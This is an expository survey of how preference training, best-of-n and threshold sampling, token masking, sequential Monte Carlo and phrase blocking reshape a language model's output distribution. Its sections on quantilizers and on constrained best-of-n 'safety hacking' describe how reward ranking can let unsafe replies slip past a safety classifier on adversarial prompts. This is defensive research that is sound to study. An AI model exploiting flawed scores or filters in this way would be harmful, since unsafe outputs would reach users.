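### Raters who prefer typical text

Another proposed cause is raters' preference for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that people favour such text even when it's no better than the alternative. A reward model trained on these choices then learns to give typical text extra reward.

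If the bonus is γ ln a(y), a reply loses reward as it becomes less likely under the starting model. Substituting this bonus into the tilted distribution raises a(y) to the power 1 + γ/β. If A to D are equally good, and γ and β are both 0.2, the power is 2 and the odds of A over D rise from 4:1 to 16:1. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to complete replies has the same effect. Even a small γ can therefore sharpen the distribution considerably when β is small.

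The algebra holds if raters give typical text a bonus, but the size of that bonus is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues report finding such a bias in existing preference data. It is hard to measure because typical text may also be clearer, and raters who reward clarity would produce a similar pattern.

### Changing the target

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning as a remedy. It gives the two parts of the penalty separate strengths, α for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The optimum is the ordinary tilted distribution raised to the power β/α, which is the same as sampling complete replies at a temperature of α/β. This keeps the replies in the same order of likelihood, which a token-level temperature may not do. They also derive a DPO-style loss, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

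They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a public set of human comparisons and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at various token-level temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with temperature alone in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six of them, it beat every alternative, including DPO with nucleus sampling and similar cut-offs. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the ordinary DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token-level temperature to 1.4 produced new names but also strings of nonsense, while Soft Preference Learning at a whole-reply temperature of 2 varied the stories with much less damage.

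They also trained a Mistral-7B model on a broader set of preferences and tested it on mathematics, taking 128 samples per problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% on pass@128, the chance that at least one of the 128 answers is correct, and needed only 84 samples to match DPO's score. On multiple-choice questions, a whole-reply temperature slightly above 1 made the model more accurate and less overconfident. The pattern fits the theory that concentration helps when the favoured approach works and hurts otherwise, although these models are small by current standards and another language model judged much of the diversity.

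But Soft Preference Learning doesn't distinguish harmful replies from other unlikely ones. If α is twice β in the five-reply example, D recovers from 0.9% to 5.9%, but E rises from 0.06% to 1.5%.

Xiao and colleagues change the penalty more drastically by dropping the cross-entropy term and setting the weight on entropy to 1. The optimum then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(reward). Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to several options, this probability matches the share of raters who would choose that reply. They apply the entropy bonus only to replies that resemble natural language, since applying it to every possible string would also reward gibberish. Compared with standard RLHF, their version reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. This improvement is unsurprising because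 the method is designed to reduce that divergence.

Matching raters' preferences makes sense for contested opinions but can be a mistake for harmful replies, because the model will keep producing them even if only a minority of raters prefers them. With the five rewards in the example, E's probability would rise to 11%, more than twice its starting value.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the same penalty but change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives each reply above a quality threshold just enough extra reward to make up for its lower starting probability. With a threshold of 0.4, replies A to D would each have a probability of 25% and E would have 0.02%. This nearly eliminates the harmful reply and maximizes variety among the benign ones but, unlike a filter, doesn't preserve their starting odds.

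When the task was to output 1 or 2, many runs with this method gave both answers about equally often. In the open-ended chat test, its two versions produced an average of 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers. They also scored higher than the standard methods on a reward model that wasn't used in training. But on a measure based on the meaning of whole replies, every trained model gave less varied replies than the starting model.

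### The case for sharpening

Sharpening can be worth the loss of variety. In the five-reply example, the average reward is 0.77 at the start, 0.81 after filtering out E and 0.94 under the tilted distribution. Filtering gains little because nineteen in twenty replies were already acceptable, and it doesn't improve those. If the scores reflect what users want, most users benefit from seeing A more often than D. A person who asks how to reset a password wants the clearest explanation and probably won't miss the other three.

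Some experiments support this. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty on mathematics with a small Qwen3 model. It found that the standard direction worked better, and suggests this is because the forward direction kept entropy higher than was useful. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO to make it more mode-seeking, citing earlier findings that this often improves performance. Mathematics is a favourable case because users judge the answer and rarely care how many different derivations the model might have given.

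Slocum and colleagues criticise RLHF, but they also offer another defence of amplifying the majority preference. In one dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random error. If all raters think A is better but sometimes click the wrong button, amplifying the majority corrects their mistakes, but if a third of them really prefer D, it overrides their taste. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the percentages alone, so choosing a small β in effect assumes that most disagreement is noise.

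A developer can keep some of the benefit while taking less probability from mediocre replies by penalizing harm far more than mediocrity. Suppose E's reward is −5 instead of 0, the other scores stay the same, and β is 1. E's probability falls to 0.015%, lower than under the original tilt, while D keeps more than two thirds of its probability. The average reward among acceptable replies is 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the filter. But ordinary comparisons would produce such a large gap only if more than 99% of raters preferred D to E. Otherwise, the developer has to identify the harmful replies separately and set the penalty by hand.

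## Accepting above a threshold or picking the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model's scores without training the language model further. They let the model write several complete replies and use the scores to decide which one the user sees.

Threshold rejection sampling works with a fixed bar:

1. Draw a reply from the starting model and score it.
2. If the score reaches the bar, return the reply.
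3. Otherwise, discard it and go back to step 1.

Best-of-n works with a fixed number of draws:

1. Draw n replies from the starting model.
2. Score all of them.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

### The cost of a threshold

Let w be the acceptance rate, the chance that a single draw reaches the bar. Each attempt costs one draw, and with probability 1 − w the process starts again from scratch. The expected number of draws T therefore satisfies

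T = 1 + (1 − w)T, so T = 1/w.

As with the filtered distribution, every reply that reaches the threshold becomes 1/w times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is −ln w. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same results for this procedure, which it calls rewind-and-repeat.

### The distribution that best-of-n produces

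Give each reply a quantile u, the share of the starting model's output that scores no higher. If no single reply is likely and no two scores tie, the quantile of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density

n u^(n−1).

This is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at quantile u. For n = 4, the factor is 4 at the very top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the tenth percentile. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor. Under this density ln u averages −1/n, so

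KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 0.636 nats for n = 4.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. It becomes exact only as the probability of the likeliest reply, δ, approaches zero. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long replies usually meet this condition, but replies to a question like "What is the capital of France?" don't, because a few short answers have most of the probability.

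The five-reply example doesn't meet it either, so it needs the exact version. Best-of-n returns a reply with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that reply and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Adding the replies' probabilities from E (worst) up to A (best) gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 1. Their fourth powers are 0.000006, 0.0005, 0.0081, 0.1296 and 1, and subtracting each from the next gives the last column below.

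| | Start | Bar just above E | Bar that admits only A and B | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, acceptable | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.571 | 0.870 |
| B, acceptable | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.429 | 0.122 |
| C, acceptable | 0.150 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.0076 |
| D, acceptable | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| E, harmful | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.000006 |
| Average draws | 1 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 4 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.542 |

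### The position of the bar

Best-of-4 nearly removes the harmful reply, E, but it also reduces D, an acceptable reply, from one in ten to one in 2,000. The odds of A over D rise from 4:1 to about 1,740:1. The variety among replies A to D falls from the equivalent of 3.5 equally likely replies to 1.5. Drawing fewer candidates has a weaker effect of the same kind, since best-of-2 leaves E at 0.25% and D at 2%.

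A threshold just above E removes only E and gives exactly the filtered distribution. If the developer raises the threshold until only A and B pass, those two keep their odds of 4 to 3, but C and D disappear, which doesn't happen even under best-of-4. Threshold rejection sampling is therefore targeted only when the threshold is on the boundary between bad and acceptable replies, and a higher threshold sharpens the distribution.

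Best-of-n has no comparable setting because it uses only the order of the scores, so the result is the same whether A and D are 0.6 points apart or 0.006. With a yes-or-no score, however, all acceptable replies tie. If the system breaks ties at random, best-of-4 returns A to D at their original relative odds unless all four draws are E. As with the tilted distribution, the sharpening comes from scoring some acceptable replies higher than others.

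Beirami and colleagues nevertheless rate best-of-n above the threshold. They compare the two by win rate, the chance that a returned reply outscores a fresh draw from the starting model, with ties counting half. This is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and exactly 1 − w/2 for a threshold that admits a fraction w of draws. If no single reply is likely and both methods use four draws on average, the threshold admits the top quarter and wins 87.5% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1.386 nats from the starting model. Best-of-4 wins about 80% of the time, with a divergence of 0.636 nats. Best-of-n therefore improves the win rate more per nat, although the threshold improves it more per draw.

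Both comparisons count a shift from D to A as an improvement. A threshold just above E has a win rate of only 52.5% in the five-reply example, but it is meant to leave the balance among the acceptable replies as it is. For a developer who wants higher scores, best-of-n is a good choice. In the experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), it came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The tilted distribution achieves that trade-off exactly, so best-of-n has much the same effect as preference optimization, without the training.

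### When the score is wrong

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives E the highest score. Best-of-n then returns E whenever it appears among the draws. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 19% for n = 4, 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. If the threshold is unchanged, all five replies pass and E's probability stays at 5%, however much computing the developer uses.

Best-of-n can multiply a reply's probability by at most n, and a threshold can multiply it by at most 1/w. Developers raise n to get better replies, which also raises the first limit, whereas drawing more replies doesn't change 1/w. But a very strict threshold gives little protection. If only the overrated E met it, users would see only E.

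Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this means for true quality. They measure regret, the amount by which the average true reward falls short of what some better distribution would achieve. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the regret of best-of-n is at most

C/n + ε√n.

ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting model's replies. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large when the starting model rarely gives the replies that the better distribution favours. If the goal were always to answer D, which starts at 0.10, C would be 10. Extra draws shrink the first term because they are more likely to include a good reply, but they enlarge the second because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which regret does grow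 like ε√n. For a threshold, the inequality behind their analysis limits the average scoring error among returned replies to ε/√w, regardless of the number of draws.

One proposed method multiplies each starting probability by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative. λ is chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so a high score can't inflate a reply's probability as much. With the rewards used earlier (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0) and β = 0.77, E drops to 0%, A rises to 52% and D falls to 5%. This still sharpens the distribution, but much less than best-of-4 does.

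In their experiments, the benefit depended on the reward model. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered grade-school mathematics problems with 8,192 draws per problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%, so best-of-n can work well when the scores are good.

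*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another remedy: lowering the scores of atypical replies, on the grounds that reward models are least reliable on them. The tests covered mathematics and reasoning problems, where being unusual rarely makes an answer more valuable. For stories or jokes, the same penalty would probably remove good replies because they are unusual.

### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers had considered limited amplification before anyone applied it to chatbots. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was concerned about agents that maximize a flawed goal, such as a trading program that makes money in a way that crashes the market. She proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions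 a human might take. Applied to replies, this is threshold rejection sampling with the acceptance rate fixed at q.

Taylor shows that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from the base distribution, or ten times when it samples from the top 10% of actions. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, because quantilizing raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The guarantee therefore covers harms the designers forgot to include in the utility function. Among strategies that keep expected harm within this bound, quantilization is optimal.

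The guarantee is only useful if the base distribution rarely causes the harm. If 5% of the starting replies are harmful, a top-10% quantilizer could in the worst case produce harmful replies half the time. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a low base rate when a human teacher supplies both the examples and the reward. Teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but they are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This is less reassuring for language models, since some comply with most of the harmful requests in a benchmark.

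MIRI also reports that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The limit on amplification can compound over successive choices. At q = 0.1, ten choices in a row allow amplification by a factor of ten billion for the whole sequence.

Fixing the acceptance rate also means discarding replies on prompts where nothing is wrong. With q = 0.95, a quantilizer removes E from the five replies, but it would still remove the lowest-scoring 5% if every reply were harmless. A fixed score threshold would keep all the replies to such a prompt.

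### Filtering for safety, then ranking for quality

A reward model that measures quality may give a high score to clear, well-organized instructions for a weapon. No threshold on that score would separate harmful replies from acceptable ones, so developers have used a second score for safety. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a Google dialogue model that scored its own candidate replies. Crowdworkers labelled conversations, and the model learned to predict their labels. The system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), and returned the top one.

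Only the first of these steps is targeted. If a system draws four replies, drops any E and returns the best of the rest, A to D have exactly the same probabilities as under plain best-of-4, because the filter changes the outcome only when all four draws are E. Picking at random from the remaining replies would instead preserve the original odds among A to D.

More recent designs mostly still rank candidate replies but account for safety differently. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes helpfulness and requires only that harmlessness reach a threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward, but only for predicted harm above a limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty is steep enough, the chosen reply can exceed the limit by only a small margin. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also subtracts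 a penalty, but sets the penalty's strength with a small calibration set so that harm stays within a limit on average. A reply can therefore still be harmful if enough others are harmless. When these designs pick the highest-scoring candidate, they sharpen the distribution over acceptable replies, as LaMDA's ranking did.

Ranking can also make a filter's mistakes more frequent in the output. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to each of 714 adversarial test prompts. They filtered the replies with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and used a reward model to rank those that passed. A separate classifier then judged whether the returned reply was safe.

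With one reward model, the unsafe share of returned replies rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking. Among the replies that passed the filter, the first reward model more often scored an unsafe one highest. The exact percentages depend on the judging classifier, which makes mistakes.

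Wachi and colleagues prove that a more accurate filter isn't enough to rule this out. If unsafe survivors are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high rewards, the chance of returning an unsafe reply approaches 1 as n grows, however rare such replies are. Choosing randomly among the survivors avoids the problem because it ignores the reward, so the unsafe share on any given prompt stays at whatever the filter let through.

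### Prompts on which almost nothing passes

A practical drawback of a fixed threshold is that the acceptance rate varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose 99 prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.95 and one has a rate of 0.001. Getting one accepted reply for every prompt then takes an average of about 11 draws per prompt, and the one difficult prompt accounts for nine tenths of the total. After 1,000 draws, that prompt still has a 37% chance of having no accepted reply. Filtering often matters most for such prompts, because the developer wants to block nearly everything the model writes in response to them.

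Developers can spend less compute on failures by rejecting replies before they are finished, or make failures rarer by fine-tuning the model on accepted replies. They still need a limit on the number of draws and a rule for what to do when the system reaches it. The simplest rule is to return nothing, as the filter-and-rank system of Wachi and colleagues does when no candidate passes. With threshold rejection sampling, returning either nothing or a fixed refusal message leaves the relative odds of acceptable replies unchanged.

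*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that draws replies from several models and tends to reject a reply that some of the models would be much less likely to write than others. Allowing more rounds of sampling leads to fewer empty responses but gives the system more chances to accept something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the rule by tossing a coin when the rounds run out, to decide whether to return nothing or pick from the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance.

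Huang and colleagues' algorithm instead returns one more draw without testing it. This is reasonable when the aim is a better answer to a mathematics problem, but with a safety filter that accepts 1% of draws, the untested reply would have a 99% chance of being one the filter would reject.

Lowering the threshold accepts more good replies but also more bad ones. *Safety Game* (2025) used Llama Guard 3 scores to compare fixed thresholds with a budget for total expected risk, which the system spreads over a mixture of candidate replies. On 440 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe requests, the best fixed threshold selected a safe reply for 338 and the risk budget did so for 419. Llama Guard 3 had rated the additional replies 10% to 50% likely to be unsafe, but people judged them safe. The budget can accept such a reply when the rest of the mixture is low-risk, so it limits the mixture's expected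 harm but doesn't hold each reply to a fixed standard.

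## Rejecting partial replies during generation

When only one reply in a thousand to a prompt is acceptable, discarding complete replies wastes almost all the computing. Software can instead check the text while the model is writing and block a bad continuation before it appears. It usually does this by token masking. Before each draw, the software finds every token that would break the rule, sets its probability to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1 and draws from those. Developers often use masking when another program will read the output, such as a SQL query or JSON data that must be valid. With masking, the software rarely has to restart a reply, but it doesn't produce the filtered distribution.

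### A two-step example

Suppose a reply has an opening and a continuation. The model picks opening X or opening Y with probability 0.5 each. After X, 90% of continuations are bad, and after Y, 10% are bad.

| Opening | Starting probability | Share of continuations that are acceptable | Product | Filtering whole replies | Replacing only bad continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
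| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Filtering whole replies removes most of those that start with X, because it discards the opening along with the bad continuation. Masking changes only what follows the opening, so half of all replies still start with X.

The filter doubles the probability of every acceptable reply, whereas masking multiplies the probability of acceptable replies that start with X by 10 and those that start with Y by only 1.11. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use Z for the share of next-token probability that the rule allows at a given step. Masking divides a reply's probability by Z at every step, and Z depends on what the model has already written. Two acceptable replies therefore keep the same odds relative to each other only if their Z values multiply to the same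 number. In this example, masking moves the distribution 1.204 nats from the original, and the filter moves it 0.693 nats.

When the check is imperfect, masking also produces a larger share of bad replies than filtering whole replies does. If the check misses one bad continuation in a hundred, about 1.0% of the replies that pass a whole-reply filter are bad. With masking, 4.2% are bad, because the model still writes the risky opening half the time.

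Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. When they masked its output with a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the mask then allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with an imaginary model that gives all strings equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

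The amplification has no fixed limit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes two letters, each A or B, and the rule forbids AA. Suppose the model starts with A half the time but follows it with B only once in 10,000 tries. AB would then appear in about one in 10,000 replies after whole-reply filtering, but in half of replies after masking.

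Common techniques for speeding up generation don't remove the problem. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, which normally preserves the large model's distribution. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a broad class of such systems, when combined with a grammar mask, samples from the stepwise distribution instead of the filtered one.

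### Restarting the reply

The simplest correction is to discard the whole partial reply and start again as soon as an error appears. This gives exactly the filtered distribution if no later text could have repaired the error. In the two-step example, after a bad continuation of X, the model chooses between X and Y again, and it needs two attempts on average to produce a reply.

Rejecting whole replies and sampling again takes many more attempts when replies are long. Melcer and colleagues note that if each token has a probability p of being an error, it takes 1/(1 − p)^d attempts on average to produce a reply of d tokens without errors. For 200 tokens, that is about 7 attempts when p is 1% and about 28,000 when p is 5%.

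Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, restarts after each error and subtracts the probability of the failed path from the model's distribution, so it never generates that path again. Melcer and colleagues observe that masking and ASAp differ mainly in how far they go back after an error, with masking going back one token and ASAp going back to the beginning. Their own method, AprAD, goes back part of the way, usually to a recent point where several tokens had substantial probability. This doesn't reproduce the filtered distribution exactly, but it causes less distortion than masking.

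They compared the three methods by prompting Mistral-7B-Instruct to write short texts that avoid one vowel. Each method produced 25 texts of up to 200 tokens, and human raters scored their quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (used the forbidden vowel every time) | 4.68 | 1 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |

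With masking, the model often began a word it couldn't finish and then misspelled it, such as "unches" for "inches". ASAp scored low because it restarted so often that it usually reached the limit of 2,000 model runs and returned only a few words. Errors were less frequent in Python programs, where the rule was to avoid undefined names, and ASAp needed only about 1.6 runs per token. On the one-fifth of tasks where the methods' outputs differed, the larger of two code models solved 22.1% with masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. Restarting is therefore practical when the model seldom breaks the rule.

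Some deployed products use a classifier to stop bad replies midway. If the system then shows a refusal instead of drawing another continuation, the replies that do finish keep their original odds, 0.05 to 0.45 in the example.

### Weighting by the chance of an acceptable ending

A system could avoid restarts altogether if it knew how each opening was likely to end. Park and colleagues write c for the probability that the model, writing freely from a given partial reply, reaches an acceptable ending. They show that the filtered distribution chooses each next token in proportion to

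(the model's probability for the token) × (c after adding the token).

This gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 for the two openings, or 10% and 90% after rescaling. Masking uses the same formula but sets c to 1 whenever an acceptable ending exists, however unlikely.

Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is usually impossible. ASAp starts with c at 1, the value masking uses, and lowers it, using samples to estimate how much probability leads to bad endings. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values, but this can take a long time. They drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B on each of 36 problems. On one measure of distance from the target, ASAp roughly halved the total error for two kinds of programming task, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

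ASAp had a mixed effect on correctness. On one problem where it converged quickly, it returned a correct program 1,588 times, against 12 for masking. On another where it converged slowly, it returned a correct program 69 times, against 363 for masking, which happened to favour the most likely outcome on that problem. ASAp restores the model's own relative probabilities among acceptable replies, so it improves accuracy only when those probabilities favour correct programs.

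### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo estimates the same correction by generating many replies in parallel. At each step, the system adds a token to every partial reply and gives each reply a weight. It then copies replies with high weights and drops those with low weights.

Suppose the system holds 1,000 partial replies, 500 starting with X and 500 with Y. At the next step, the mask allows 10% of the probability after X and 90% after Y, so each X reply gets a weight of 0.1 and each Y reply a weight of 0.9. The total weight is 50 for the X group and 450 for the Y group. Drawing 1,000 partial replies in proportion to weight leaves about 100 that start with X and 900 that start with Y, the same ratio the filter would produce. With only one partial reply, there are no others to compare it with, so the method is the same as masking.

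Here the system detects the problem as soon as it checks the second step. In a long reply, an opening may cause trouble only hundreds of tokens later, after the system has dropped most of the alternatives. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the eventual outcome from a partial reply, and they call this prediction a twist function. For a yes-or-no rule, the ideal twist is proportional to Park and colleagues' c. If the final score is exp(reward/β), the same algorithm samples from the tilted distribution, so whether sequential Monte Carlo removes only bad outputs or sharpens the whole distribution depends on the score it uses.

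Lipkin and colleagues reduce the cost of checking tokens, since vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and some checks are slow. Their algorithm draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the algorithm removes it and draws again from the rest. This has the same distribution as masking but typically needs only two or three checks per step. To estimate Z for the weights, the algorithm continues until it finds a second valid token, then calculates

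(1 − total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections).

If X has one bad continuation with probability 0.9 and one acceptable continuation with probability 0.1, the estimate equals 1 in 1% of runs, 0.5 in 9% and 0.05 in 90%. Its average over runs is exactly 0.1, the true value of Z, and sequential Monte Carlo only needs the estimate to be right on average.

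They tested the method on five tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The stepwise column shows results for their faster equivalent of masking, the corrected column for five parallel replies, and the last column for drawing ten complete replies and keeping the valid ones.

| Task | Stepwise | Corrected | Whole-reply rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal in code | 18.0% | 52.8% | 20.5% |
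| JSON documents | 78.1% | 90.3% | 84.5% |
| Database queries | 56.9% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Molecules (score for drug-likeness) | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.539 |
| Text patterns | 99.3% | 99.0% | 78.1% |

The correction helped on the first three tasks and made no clear difference on the last two. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the stepwise check. On the last two tasks, the check allows a token only if some valid ending remains possible. On the three tasks where the correction helped, it took about three to five times as long as the stepwise method. The task scores measure whether outputs are right or useful, so they are only indirect evidence that acceptable outputs keep their original odds.

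### Cutting off improbable tokens

Nucleus sampling and similar cut-offs also remove tokens one step at a time, but they use the model's own probabilities instead of an outside rule. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With the fraction set to 0.2, the threshold is 0.19 when the top token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.01 when the top token has a probability of 0.05, so more tokens remain when no token is very likely.

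If each of the five replies is treated as a single token, min-p at 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.08 and removes only E. Nucleus sampling with a total of 0.9 also removes only E. Both methods produce the filtered distribution here only because the harmful reply is also the least likely. Unlike a lower temperature, these cut-offs don't change the relative odds among A to D.

The two controls also work together. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the original distribution more even but doubles E's probability to about 11%. Removing E before raising the temperature leaves A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.34, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.17. But over many tokens, a cut-off distorts the odds among complete replies in the same way as a mask, because it discards more probability at some steps than at others.

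Researchers dispute whether min-p works better than older cut-offs. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* and claimed that it produces better and more diverse text than other samplers. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined their four lines of evidence: human ratings, benchmark scores, ratings by language models and adoption by developers. It concluded that min-p does not improve quality, diversity or the trade-off between them relative to commonly used samplers. The re-analysis is hard to dismiss because it examined the original data and code. Min-p may still be a reasonable cut-off, but its claimed advantage has not been established.

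### Blocking phrases and what replaces them

Some unwanted text is too common for a cut-off to remove. Language models overuse certain phrases and names, which writers call "slop". A phrase blocker checks the output for listed phrases, and when one appears, it goes back to where the phrase began and samples again. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes one such tool, the antislop sampler by Paech and colleagues, which needs access to the model's token probabilities.

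Even an exact filter can produce a new overused phrase. If A in the five-reply example were an overused phrase, removing it would raise B from 30% to 50%, a larger share than A had before. A new overused phrase therefore does not prove that the method distorted the odds among the remaining replies.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured which names replace suppressed ones. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, most of them based on five pictograms, and extracted 88,919 fictional characters. They compared ordinary generation with seven ways of reducing repetition. In one, they listed the model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told it not to use them. Because this is an instruction rather than a block on tokens, it can also change the model's other choices.

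The main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters from the same model and method share a name. It has two parts, one from known names, which made up at least 2% of the model's ordinary output, and one from all other names. The last column shows the strict version of speculative naming, the paper's own method.

| | Ordinary generation | 20 names forbidden | Speculative naming |
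|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters share a name | 7.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Part from known names | 7.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Part from other names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of the most common name | 20.9% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| Names in an official register (English) | 52.2% | 20.2% | 43.7% |

Banning names shifted some of the repetition to new ones. In one version of Gemma 3, Tiber appeared 68 times in about 200 stories without the ban, and Hemlock appeared 44 times with it. Ministral 3 used Elias 30 times without the ban and Veyra 42 times with it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect and say that lists of banned names merely move the repetition to other names. Their averages support a weaker claim, since the increase among other names offset less than a fifth of the decrease among known ones.

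The replacement names were also less natural. The share found in official registers more than halved in English and fell from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but once it received the list, it named them often and used the name Zorvath 78 times. A filter that only removed names from its ordinary output couldn't have caused this change.

Speculative naming has the model write a story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names, each with a stated probability. The software penalizes sets containing names that were common in the model's ordinary output or earlier in the same run. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name has a frequency below 2% in both, or the least repetitive set if none qualifies. It uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Most of the improvement comes from asking for several sets rather than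 from blocking, since doing so without any penalty cut repetition by 89%.

Three readers, including one of the study's authors, compared these stories with ordinary ones in a blind test and showed no significant preference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict version repeats names less often than human fiction does. The strict version therefore makes the whole distribution of names more even, in addition to removing overused ones.

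## Training a model to make bad outputs less likely

A filter has to check every reply the model writes. A developer can instead train the model so that it rarely writes the bad output. The simplest way is to add a loss that penalizes the probability of that output. Such a loss doesn't specify where the removed probability should go, and the results vary widely. In one experiment, a model kept its range of correct answers. In another, a model refused fewer harmful requests after training on refusals.

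### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the token that comes next in a real text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a loss for tokens that shouldn't come next. For an unwanted token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0, about 0.05 when p is 0.05, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

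The unwanted tokens here were repetitions. A model that always picks the most likely next word can fall into a loop, and one example repeats the word "Portuguese" until the text ends. When a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles continued passages in this way, about 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in the human originals.

They tried two versions of the loss. The token-level version works on real text, and at each position it adds

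−α Σ log(1 − p(c))

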